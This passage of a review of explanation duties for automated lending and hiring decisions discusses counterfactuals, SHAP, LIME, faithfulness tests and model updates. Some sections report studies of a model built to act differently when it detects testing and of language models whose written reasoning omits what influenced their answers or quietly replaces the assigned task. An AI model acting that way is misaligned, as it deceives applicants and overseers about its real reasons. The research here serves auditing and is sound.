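distance = sum of (size of each change ÷ typical spread of that factor)

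The applicant refused by version 1 of the small credit model would have passed with 15,000 euros more income, three more years at her address or no missed payment. If the typical spreads were 10,000 euros, four years and one missed payment, the distances would be 1.5, 0.75 and 1. The search would choose the three extra years because that distance is the smallest, but she cannot speed them up. The paper recommends giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the smallest change is not always the most useful.

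The lender can do the same with a neural network by testing altered applications on it. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by entering the altered application and seeing whether it passes. Other computed reasons come from a simpler model that imitates the original around the person's data. The paper shows that raising a factor can appear to help or hurt, depending on how wide a range of data the simpler model covers.

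Because models change, the paper proposes that companies either work out counterfactuals automatically when they make each decision or keep a copy of the model and work them out later. A lender that stored "would have passed without the missed payment" with the refusal could replace version 1 the next day and still give a correct answer. In 2017 the paper presented this as something companies might offer voluntarily, since it denied that the GDPR required it. The proposal has mattered more since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual could be a sufficient explanation.

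One objection is that the advice goes out of date. A second applicant earns 20,000 euros, has lived at her address for five years and has never missed a payment. Version 1 gives her 9 points, so the lender refuses her and tells her that one more year at her address would have been enough. She waits a year and reapplies, but by then the lender is using version 2, which gives more weight to income and less to years at an address. It gives her 6 points for income and 3 for her six years, a total of 9, so the lender refuses her again.

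Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that counterfactuals work as advice only if the model changes little. If it changes more, they suggest, the company could "freeze" the old model for a rejected applicant, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated condition within a set time. They add that the explanation of the first refusal remains true even if the model later changes. That is right, and it is enough for an applicant who wants to contest the refusal, but one who wants to do better next time needs the promise. A lender may hesitate to make it, because it would have to lend to people who are too risky according to its newer model.

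Loredan offers a more recent version of this position, written after the Court's ruling. She bases it on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start, and she treats explanations as part of that requirement. But she also writes that systems which continuously update themselves on user feedback are virtually impossible to replicate. This is a serious problem for a company that plans to work out its explanations after the decisions. It matters less if the company produces each explanation together with the decision, although an authority checking the explanation would still need the system as it was at the time. The company would also have to run its altered applications on a copy of the system, since a system that learns from every case might learn from the tests too.

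### Replacing opaque models with interpretable ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation cannot make an opaque model acceptable. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, she says, and the company could use it to make the decisions. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and people reading it cannot tell whether it is wrong for them.

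An explanation can also predict the model's output correctly and still name the wrong factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS's scores. Its model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A defendant who relied on ProPublica's model might have contested a factor that COMPAS never considered.

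In 2018 Rudin complained that the GDPR did not clearly require explanations to be accurate or faithful. The Court has since come close to requiring this with the words "actually applied", and Regulation B already required lenders to give the factors "actually considered or scored". If she is right about computed reasons, lenders with opaque models risk breaking both laws whenever they give such reasons.

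Rudin disputes the usual objection that opaque models are more accurate. She calls it a myth, at least for data in which each column means something, such as income or the number of late payments. Her theoretical argument is about what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict almost as well as the best one. This set is often large because limited data usually cannot single out one best model. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model simple enough to read. She also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Her team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the opaque models did no better.

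Rudin adds that interpretability can improve accuracy over time. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. The large gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them before the next round. A lender that retrains every month therefore has reason to expect better updates from a model its staff can read.

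Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also distrust computed reasons, calling them "fool's gold" for lawmakers, but they don't share her optimism. They think that choosing an interpretable model can mean accepting a less accurate one, and they would rather lawmakers faced that trade-off openly. In lending, a less accurate model means more refusals of people who would have repaid, more loans to people who won't, or both.

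Rudin also finds counterfactual explanations inadequate. The most useful one names the change that is easiest for the applicant, but the lender rarely knows whether she would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job, and she may not know until she tries. With an interpretable model, she could look at the rules and choose what to change. The model can have many rules, because a lender could refuse people under any of several hundred conditions and still show each applicant only the condition that applied to them.

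Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stronger would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker law looks like the better first step because it would produce the evidence needed to settle her dispute with Babic and Cohen.

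Either law would help only in part when systems change. A snapshot of version 1 is a single line of arithmetic, so the lender can store it with every refusal and recalculate the 7 points years later. But an interpretable model does not keep the reasons stable. Rudin acknowledges that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree. She sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose among equally accurate trees. However, a borrower whose circumstances have not changed could get different reasons after every retraining, though they would be true each time.

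Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to language models. An employer that uses one to read CVs would have to turn each CV into a few clear facts before it could replace the model with a short formula, and that conversion could be as opaque as the model. Interpretable models need not be formulas, though. Rudin describes neural networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. Her argument also relies on an expert who reads the model and decides whether to use it, but a self-evolving system by definition makes some changes without anyone's approval.

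### Governing how companies test and update their systems

A third group of scholars thinks the law relies too much on explanations, whether or not companies can produce them. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, compare the right to an explanation with consent on the internet. People may refuse to share their data, but most click to accept terms they have not read and could not negotiate. They argue that most people who get an explanation will likewise lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They call the belief that explanations will give people control a "transparency fallacy". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they consider explanations more feasible than commonly thought, so their criticism would hold even if Rudin were wrong about computed reasons.

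They also suspect that explanations work worst for the people most likely to ask for them. Someone who finds a decision strange may well be an unusual case, and a simplified account of a model leaves out unusual cases first. In 2017 they knew of no research that had tested this. Some inputs may also mean nothing to anyone. They cite a 2014 presentation in which LinkedIn said it held more than 100,000 variables on each user, and point out that many such variables are abstract, such as the time a person takes to click.

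Another part of the argument is that algorithms often harm groups, while data protection law gives rights to individuals. An update can harm a group even if every individual explanation is true. When version 2 refuses the second applicant, the lender can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with two more years at her address or about 3,300 euros more income. It does not have to tell her that version 1 would now have accepted her, or that the update has made credit harder to get for people with low incomes who have lived in one place for a long time. Someone who ran both versions on the same thousand applications would quickly see the effect on that group.

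In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish between explaining a rule and justifying it. They discuss a model that had learned to treat asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, because they sought help sooner and got more intensive treatment. The researchers spotted the problem because the rule contradicted common knowledge about asthma. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds unexpected patterns, and people cannot use common sense to tell a strange but valid pattern from a mistake.

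Selbst and Barocas point out that even a sensible rule can serve a bad purpose. A lender could use the same prediction of default to price loans fairly or to find vulnerable people and overcharge them. They therefore want companies to document their goals, the choices they made in building the model, and how their staff use its output. Companies could publish this in an impact statement, like the ones US law requires for projects that affect the environment, or disclose it in a lawsuit. Edwards and Veale would give regulators and civil society groups the means to review whole systems and make more use of the GDPR's rules on impact assessments and certification.

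Selbst and Barocas are especially critical of counterfactual explanations. They say these explanations take the rules as given and leave affected people to adapt to them, so the company that wrote the rules escapes responsibility for a bad result. This criticism is fair if counterfactuals are the only safeguard, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell do not propose that, and they concede that counterfactuals cannot provide the statistical evidence needed to test a system for bias.

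The main objection to this third position is that a review of the whole system may miss an error in one person's file. If the first applicant never missed a payment, she is best placed to know it, but she will look for the mistake only if the lender tells her that it counted a missed payment against her. Nannini describes a deeper version of the objection from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests in systems they did not choose to join.

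Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations show respect for people and help them act, and cite research by Tom Tyler showing that people find a procedure fairer if it treats them well, even when they lose. They regard these as separate goals, and say that meeting them does not show whether a decision was justified. Edwards and Veale want the law to focus less on individual rights, but do not propose abolishing them. On this reading, their argument is a case for adding duties on testing, and it is convincing. It is much weaker as a case for replacing explanations, because nothing in it would help the applicant with the wrong entry in her file.

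An impact statement also describes the system that existed when the company wrote it. If an agent has learned a new preference since then, the statement will not mention it, so a law based on documents would have to specify which changes require a new statement. The EU's AI Act attempts this with its rules on substantial modifications. Colorado, by contrast, dropped mandatory impact assessments but kept disclosures to affected people, though Edwards and Veale would presumably have preferred the reverse.

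### Reducing the duties

The argument that the duties cost too much comes mainly from companies and governments. Since 2025 it has influenced the CFPB's withdrawal of its circulars, the European Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, and Colorado's second AI Act, which is narrower than the first.

These measures would apply the duties to fewer decisions and require less detail, without abolishing explanations altogether. Supporters make three claims about costs, each of which is more pressing when systems keep changing.

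The first view is that compliance is expensive. A company with a fixed model can prepare its explanations once, but a company that updates its model every month has to recheck its explanation method for each version and keep the old versions. Nannini reports concern among researchers that tailoring an explanation to every decision may become unmanageable for large-scale systems. Even Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who present counterfactuals as a light burden, say that working them out for every decision as it is made may cost too much. The claim is less persuasive for ordinary credit scoring, since US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. It is strongest for self-evolving systems, which may produce a new version to store after every case.

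The second drawback is the loss of trade secrets, which Dun & Bradstreet, SCHUFA and the US Chamber of Commerce all raised as an objection. Counterfactuals partly meet this concern, because each reveals only a few facts about how the model treats one person. Edwards and Veale also think it would be difficult to rebuild a whole model from explanations given to individuals. Rudin doubts that secrecy protects a well-designed score from manipulation, because the steps that improve a person's credit score should also make them a better borrower. But she accepts that companies profit from secrecy, and suggests paying developers a lump sum to release interpretable models. She also warns that her stronger law could discourage companies from taking part if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

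The third drawback is delay. If a company must prepare new explanations or a new assessment before each update, it may update less often and keep using a model whose predictions are getting worse, as they did in Amed and colleagues' trials. Delay can also hurt people directly. The first applicant would pass under version 2, so each month of delay would mean more people like her are refused loans. But delay would have helped the second applicant, because version 1 would have accepted her when she reapplied. The company can find out whether an update is an improvement, and for whom, only by testing it. The risk of delay is therefore a better argument for quick tests than for no tests.

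Critics reply that lighter duties would leave people unable to discover mistakes. Business groups answer that the law should focus on decisions in which the system really mattered, which is why the Chamber welcomed Colorado's narrower definition of material influence. The philosophers Munch, Bjerring and Mainz, cited by Nannini, offer limited support for this view. They argue that high-stakes decisions call for a right to an explanation, while low-stakes ones may not. A refused mortgage or a rejected job application would still count as high-stakes, so their argument gives companies little relief for the decisions covered by EU and US laws.

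A more fundamental reply is that a company should not use a system for serious decisions if it cannot explain those decisions. Nannini attributes this reading of the GDPR to Selbst and Powles, and the judge in the Houston teachers' case took a similar position on secret algorithms in public employment. Opponents of the duties would say that this deprives everyone of better models. The size of that loss depends on whether Rudin is right that interpretable models perform as well.

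### Where the views divide

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a company's secrets should count against a person's wish to know why it refused her. Evidence cannot settle that. But much of it depends on three questions of fact and one of law:

1. Do computed reasons match what the model did? If they usually do, the case for banning opaque models loses much of its force. If they often don't, companies that send them out may be breaking the law already.
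2. Does an explanation still hold after the model is updated? The answer decides whether people can rely on it as advice, and how much a promise to honour it would cost the company.
3. Can a company reconstruct a past decision when the system has rewritten itself? If it cannot, it has to produce the explanation at the time of the decision, and nobody may be able to check that explanation later.
4. When does the law require a new assessment of a changed system? A high threshold could let harmful updates through without review, while a low one could delay the updates that would have helped.

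## Whether computed reasons match what the model did

EU and US law require reasons that describe what the model did, but Rudin argues that computed reasons are bound to be wrong for some people. Tests on credit data suggest that the better methods of computing reasons usually name factors that mattered, but which factor comes first depends on choices the lender makes and the applicant never sees. Language models' explanations are more doubtful, because the reasoning these models write out often omits what drove their answers.

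### Dividing a score among the factors

One popular method uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the rule to models under the name SHAP. SHAP treats factors such as income as the players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among them. The reference score can be an average over many people or the score of one approved applicant.

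To find one factor's share, the software starts with the reference person and swaps in some of the applicant's values. It then swaps in the factor in question as well and records how much the score changes. It does this for every possible group of the other factors and takes a weighted average, called the Shapley value:

share of factor i = sum, over all groups S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

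Here n is the number of factors and |S| is the number in group S. The value v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.

Version 1 of the small credit model gave the refused applicant a score of 7, based on her income of 30,000 euros, four years at her address and one missed payment. The reference applicant earns 40,000 euros, has also lived at one address for four years and has never missed a payment. That applicant scores 12, which leaves a difference of 5 points to explain. The missed payment can be added to four groups of other factors: none, income alone, years alone, or both. The formula weights these groups 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The missed payment lowers the score by 3 in every case, so its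 share is −3.

In a linear model like this one, a factor's effect doesn't depend on the other factors, so the formula for each share reduces to the factor's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. For income, that is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. The table repeats the calculation with a reference person who earns 50,000 euros and scores 14.

| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Share, reference income 4 | Share, reference income 5 |
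|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands of euros) | 2 | 3 | −2 | −4 |
| Years at address | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | | | −5 | −7 |

The main reason for her low score is the missed payment when the calculation uses the first reference, and her income when it uses the second. Both calculations are correct, even though she and the model are the same in each.

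Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference being explained, a missing factor must get a share of zero, and a factor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the factor has a larger effect. The proof takes the reference as given, so a lender cannot use it to decide which reference to use.

Opaque models add two complications. With 20 factors, each one has to be tested with more than 500,000 groups of the others, so software that has to work with any kind of model estimates the shares from a sample of those groups. Factors can also interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a model that adds 4 units of risk if an applicant has both a short credit history and high balances relative to her credit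 limits. Late payments add 3 units on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 units each to the short history and the high balances, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the balances alone would remove all 4 units. If the credit agency had recorded the balances wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check them.

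### Imitating the model and searching for a counterfactual

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes a different approach. It makes thousands of altered copies of one application and runs them all through the model. It then looks for a short weighted sum of factors that reproduces the model's outputs, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

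sum over altered copies z of closeness(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where f is the opaque model, and it limits how many factors g may use.

If LIME kept the original units and all three factors, it would recover version 1's weights of 2, 1 and −3, because that formula is the same everywhere. Those weights describe how the applicant's score would respond to a change, whereas Shapley values compare her with others, so the two methods can produce different lists without either being wrong. A more basic problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, is that there may be no weighted sum that fits the model well if its behaviour is very uneven even close to the applicant. The software can estimate how good the fit is, and they suggest showing that estimate to the user.

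The search for the nearest counterfactual in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* also comes down to a formula. It chooses the altered application x′ that minimises

λ × [ f(x′) − target ]² + distance(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises moving far from the real application x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. It can start from several random points and keep the different answers as alternative explanations. Researchers use nearly the same technique to fool image classifiers with changes too small to see, and the paper warns that the search can likewise produce data no real person could have.

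A counterfactual is easy to check on the model, but it can leave out an important factor. The paper describes a small neural network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, but those for white students did not. A counterfactual that mentions race therefore shows that race affected the prediction, but one that leaves it out doesn't show that race had no effect.

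### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers have several ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful, and these can give conflicting results. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. The lender's explanation mentions only the bankruptcy. It passes a test called sufficiency, which removes every factor except the bankruptcy and checks whether the model still refuses the applicant. Another test, called comprehensiveness, removes only the bankruptcy and checks whether the refusal goes away. The explanation fails this test because the model still refuses him for the court judgment.

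Shanklin and colleagues compare these two tests with a third, which checks how well an explanation predicts the effect of small changes. For any two of the three tests, they found cases where the two rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete unless someone specifies what the explanation claims. This seems right, and it weakens a vendor's claim that its tool is faithful if the vendor does not name the test. The applicant with the bankruptcy needs an explanation that passes the comprehensiveness test, since otherwise he could pay off the debt, reapply and be refused again.

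### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy pushing the prediction towards refusal and another showed it pushing towards approval.

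The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four sets of data, including the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and a German set of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so one method tended to rank high the factors that the other ranked low. Disagreement was generally greater on the German loan data, which had 20 factors compared with seven in the COMPAS data. Neural networks produced similar or greater disagreement compared with logistic regression. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up survey on how people resolve such conflicts, respondents either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

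Later work on credit finds less disagreement about which factors matter than about their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors for a credit-risk model, but the factor LIME ranked first, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. In the same study, it took eight of the 17 factors to account for 80 percent of total importance, so a notice with four reasons would leave out a good deal even if it listed the right four.

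*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest factors kept their ranks, while the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. The first reason on a notice is therefore probably more reliable than the last.

### Testing the tools on rejected applicants

Disagreement shows that the lender's choice of method matters, but not which method is better. The most useful evidence on that comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the US research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. The study used 3,000 credit card applicants whom a model would have rejected because it put their risk of default above 10 percent. Five technology companies and four open-source tools each had to identify four drivers of every rejection.

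In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named factors. If the model would have accepted that person, something other than those four must have mattered. In the second test, they improved the four factors and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The results below are averages for the more complex models, some of which used hundreds of factors.

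| How the tool chose four factors | Similar applicants the model accepted | Rejected applicants who passed after the four factors improved |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best tools clearly beat chance, but LIME hardly did. Some SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their effect regardless of direction, and these did noticeably worse. Such a tool can list a factor that helped the applicant.

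LIME did better on a logistic regression model. SHAP still did better than LIME on the first test, but LIME beat it on the second, where 16 percent of applicants passed with LIME and 9 percent with SHAP. A lender therefore cannot assume that one tool suits every model or every definition of faithfulness.

The researchers also asked companies to find each rejected applicant a realistic path to approval within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often did not lead to approval unless they were very numerous or impractically large. Each factor has little effect in a model with hundreds of them, so there may be no short list of changes that an applicant could realistically make to get approved.

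The study used real credit records, so nobody knew the true drivers, and the researchers could compare the tools only with each other and with chance. They also did not test the last step, in which a lender turns technical factors into the phrases on a notice, because the data provider had hidden the factors' names and few of the companies offered that service. A lender could lose much of a good tool's accuracy in this step by reducing hundreds of factors to four standard phrases.

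### How much the reference person matters

In a simulation, researchers know what drives defaults because they write the rules. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a model on simulated credit records and computed the reasons for 400 refusals in each of five runs. They also computed reasons from the true risks. The two sets had the same leading reason for 93 percent of applicants when the reference people stayed the same, so the model's errors rarely changed the leading reason.

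Changing the comparison group had a much larger effect. The researchers first compared each refused applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, and then with those among them whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. The main reason changed for 32 percent of applicants. In one case, which the researchers chose because the change was extreme, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of the available card limit. In the comparison with the broad sample, the main reason was the overdue account. The similar applicants all had overdue accounts too, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average, so card use became the main reason.

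This effect also appeared in the small credit model, and it suggests that Rudin's criticism covers only part of the problem. The software can calculate every share correctly without settling which reason the applicant should hear first. US rules leave the choice of reference partly to the lender.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing rejected applicants with a reference person close to the pass mark, since a notice should tell people where they fell short. The procedure they examine, which Wells Fargo researchers proposed for adverse action notices, permits such a reference, but its worked example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. A very strong reference person can make a modest income look like the main problem even when a single missed payment made the difference between passing and failing. Lenders could reduce the confusion by telling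 applicants which reference they used.

### Models built to deceive

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered data, and many of the altered records look unlike any real person's. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such records, then built a combined model that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected a test.

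On the German loan data, the model decided real cases purely by gender, but when someone tested it, it used the size of the loan payments relative to income. On the COMPAS data, it decided real cases by race and switched to made-up factors unrelated to race when tested. The paper reports that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for anyone in the test sets.

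A lender would have to carry out this attack deliberately, and an examiner who could read its code would probably notice the switch, but one who could only submit test applications might not. A search for counterfactuals also uses altered applications, so a lender could in principle manipulate its results in the same way. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). It is safer for supervisors to rerun real past applications, which the model cannot distinguish from ordinary business, and to ask for access to the model itself.

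### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write their own reasons, and many now produce step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An employer that used one to rank CVs might be tempted to copy that reasoning into its reply to a rejected candidate.

In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test of whether such reasoning includes what influenced the answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes how the researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, then gave separate copies of the models the same questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasoning would include the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's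 39 percent. When the hint was information the model appeared to have obtained without authorisation, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for DeepSeek.

Other researchers have looked for the same problem without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines cases where a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and changes its arguments to fit. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on what it wrote. The review also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows the user. A company that sends out only the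 text shown to the user could therefore be sending the less reliable version.

Reasoning can also mislead without hiding anything obvious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave three models, now fairly old, tasks in which they had to stick to a source document. On one group of documents, Claude Sonnet's reasoning argued in 65 percent of cases that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly followed the instruction. The paper treats Claude's pattern as the most concerning because the reasoning looks responsible, and readers who have not seen the original instruction cannot tell that the model replaced the task. A rejected job candidate who had not seen the employer's criteria would likewise be unable to tell if a model had set them aside and argued well for its own.

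These figures come from exam questions and document tasks, so they do not show how often a hiring tool would omit the real reason. Employers also cannot easily look up how their own model performs. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety framework reports. The paper cites an outside test of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues as a way to compare developers.

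For now, an employer should check the model's written reasoning before using it. The employer can change a fact the reasoning relies on, such as years of experience, and see whether the candidate's rank changes. It is just as important to change facts the reasoning does not mention, such as a name or a graduation date, because the Anthropic researchers found the omissions this way.

### Reading a model's internals

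Researchers can also look inside the network, for example with activation patching. They run the model on two versions of a CV that differ in a single fact, copy part of the network's internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that part of the network carries the fact's influence. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) cites a study that uses this technique to examine models' explanations and another that checks written reasoning against the network's own computation.

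For a single decision, patching adds fairly little to what changing the CV and rerunning the model can show. Rerunning shows that the graduation date mattered, and patching might also show whether it mattered because the model had estimated the candidate's age. A discrimination claim could depend on that. But patching requires access to the network's internal state, which an employer that rents a model through a cloud service usually lacks. Someone also has to work out what each part of the network represents, and can get that wrong. Patching is therefore better suited to a developer's or regulator's investigation than to explaining thousands of rejections.

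A company could instead use a network whose internals are readable by design. *XNNTab* (2025) does this for data in tables. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into features people can interpret. On six of seven datasets, it scored within about 0.02 of the opaque method XGBoost on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. On the seventh, it was 0.06 behind.

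### How accurate interpretable models are

Recent comparisons on data in tables mostly support Rudin's claim that interpretable models predict about as well as opaque ones, provided the lender picks a good interpretable model.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is often the best-performing candidate. It learns a separate curve for each factor, and sometimes a joint effect for a pair of factors, then adds them up. Staff can plot each curve to see, for example, how the score changes as income rises. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. It measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a defaulter) above a randomly chosen negative one. EBM averaged 0.9188, slightly ahead of two opaque methods, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168).

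That lead comes from 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real datasets, the paper's averages imply scores of about 0.908 for EBM and 0.908 to 0.909 for the opaque methods, which is practically a tie. The paper's own models, designed to be more compact and easier to read, trailed the top three by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found the same on health survey data. EBM's AUC was 0.8430, compared with 0.8430 to 0.8440 for boosted trees, a neural network and TabICL, a large model pre-trained for tables. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a gap under 0.005 as unimportant. EBM scored about 88,000 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

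Simpler models sometimes perform much worse than complex ones. In the *XNNTab* comparison, logistic regression scored 0.701 against XGBoost's 0.716 on one dataset, but it trailed by more than 0.4 on three of the seven, including one where it scored 0.224 against 0.638. Babic and Cohen's warning about lost accuracy is therefore fair for some interpretable models, including the kind lenders have used longest. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the sparsest possible model take much longer to train, which could matter to a lender that retrains every month.

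Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even a model whose weights are all visible is not interpretable if hundreds of factors contribute significantly, because nobody can follow it. An interpretable model still has the problem of the reference person, as version 1 showed, but it leaves no doubt about the calculation. An applicant or a regulator could therefore see that the lender's choice of reference had produced the answer.

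### What would settle the question

A fair test would run commercial tools, as FinRegLab did, on a lending model for which researchers know the factors that determine its decisions, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. It should score both the list of factors and the final wording on the notice. Regulators would first have to decide which people to compare applicants with and how to treat factors that interact, because a tool built on different choices could fail the test even if its results were correct for those choices.

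Such a test would not show how a particular lender performs. To check that, a supervisor could take a sample of real refusals, improve the factors each notice names, and see whether the model's output improves more than when other factors change. For a hiring tool, the supervisor could submit pairs of CVs that differ in one fact and check whether the stated reasons mention that fact whenever it changes the ranking.

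Comparing the accuracy of interpretable and black-box models in lending requires lenders' own data, because public datasets are small and often old. Rudin's proposed reporting duty would supply it. If the accuracy gap were as small as it is on public data, most lenders could do without computed reasons, and it would matter much less whether those reasons are faithful. Employers that use language models to read CVs do not yet have an equally accurate interpretable model to switch to, so the reliability of stated reasons matters most for them.

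## Whether an explanation still holds after the model is updated

An accurate explanation of a past refusal stays accurate after an update, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out, but the update can change what the person has to do to be accepted next time. In experiments, the share of advice available under the old model that became invalid after an update has ranged from none to all. Researchers have found ways to make advice last longer, but following it usually requires more from the person.

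### One applicant under two versions

Version 2 of the small credit model happened to accept the applicant whom version 1 had refused. Suppose that within a few months the lender moves on to a stricter version 3, which computes

score = 4 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) + years at current address − 2 × missed payments

and has a pass mark of 17. The applicant still earns 30,000 euros, has lived at her address for four years and has one missed payment on her record. She scores 12 + 4 − 2 = 14, so version 3 refuses her too. The table gives her score under each version if one fact about her were different.

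| Change | Version 1 (pass mark 10) | Version 3 (pass mark 17) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 14 |
| No missed payment | 10 | 16 |
| Income of 45,000 euros | 10 | 20 |
| Seven years at her address | 10 | 17 |

If the lender told her after the first refusal that she would have passed without the missed payment, that is still true. But it no longer works as advice, because a clean record now leaves her one point short. A higher income or three more years at her address would still be enough. She could not have known which of these changes would still be enough after the update, since each would have brought her to exactly 10 points under version 1.

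The main reason for the refusal changes as well. Compared with the reference applicant who earns 40,000 euros, she lost the most points under version 1 for the missed payment. Under version 3, she loses 4 points for her income and only 2 for the missed payment. If the lender used version 3 to answer a late question about the first refusal, it would give the wrong main reason. The mistake would be hard to spot because both versions refuse her. Version 2 gives her a passing score, so the lender would have noticed the problem if it had used that version to explain the refusal.

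Now suppose the missed payment was the credit agency's error and the agency has corrected it. If she contests the original refusal and the lender recalculates her score with version 1, she scores 10 and should have had the loan. If she reapplies instead, version 3 gives her 16 and the lender refuses her. She would do better to contest the old decision, though few applicants would know that.

### How often updates invalidate advice

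Researchers call advice on how to get a better result "recourse". Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often it still works after a model is updated. They trained a model on one set of data and found a small change for each rejected person that would have reversed the result. They then trained the same type of model on newer or different data and checked whether it would accept the changed applications. For five of the six types of model they tested, the table gives the percentage of changed applications that the second model rejected when the changes were found by searching for the nearest counterfactual.

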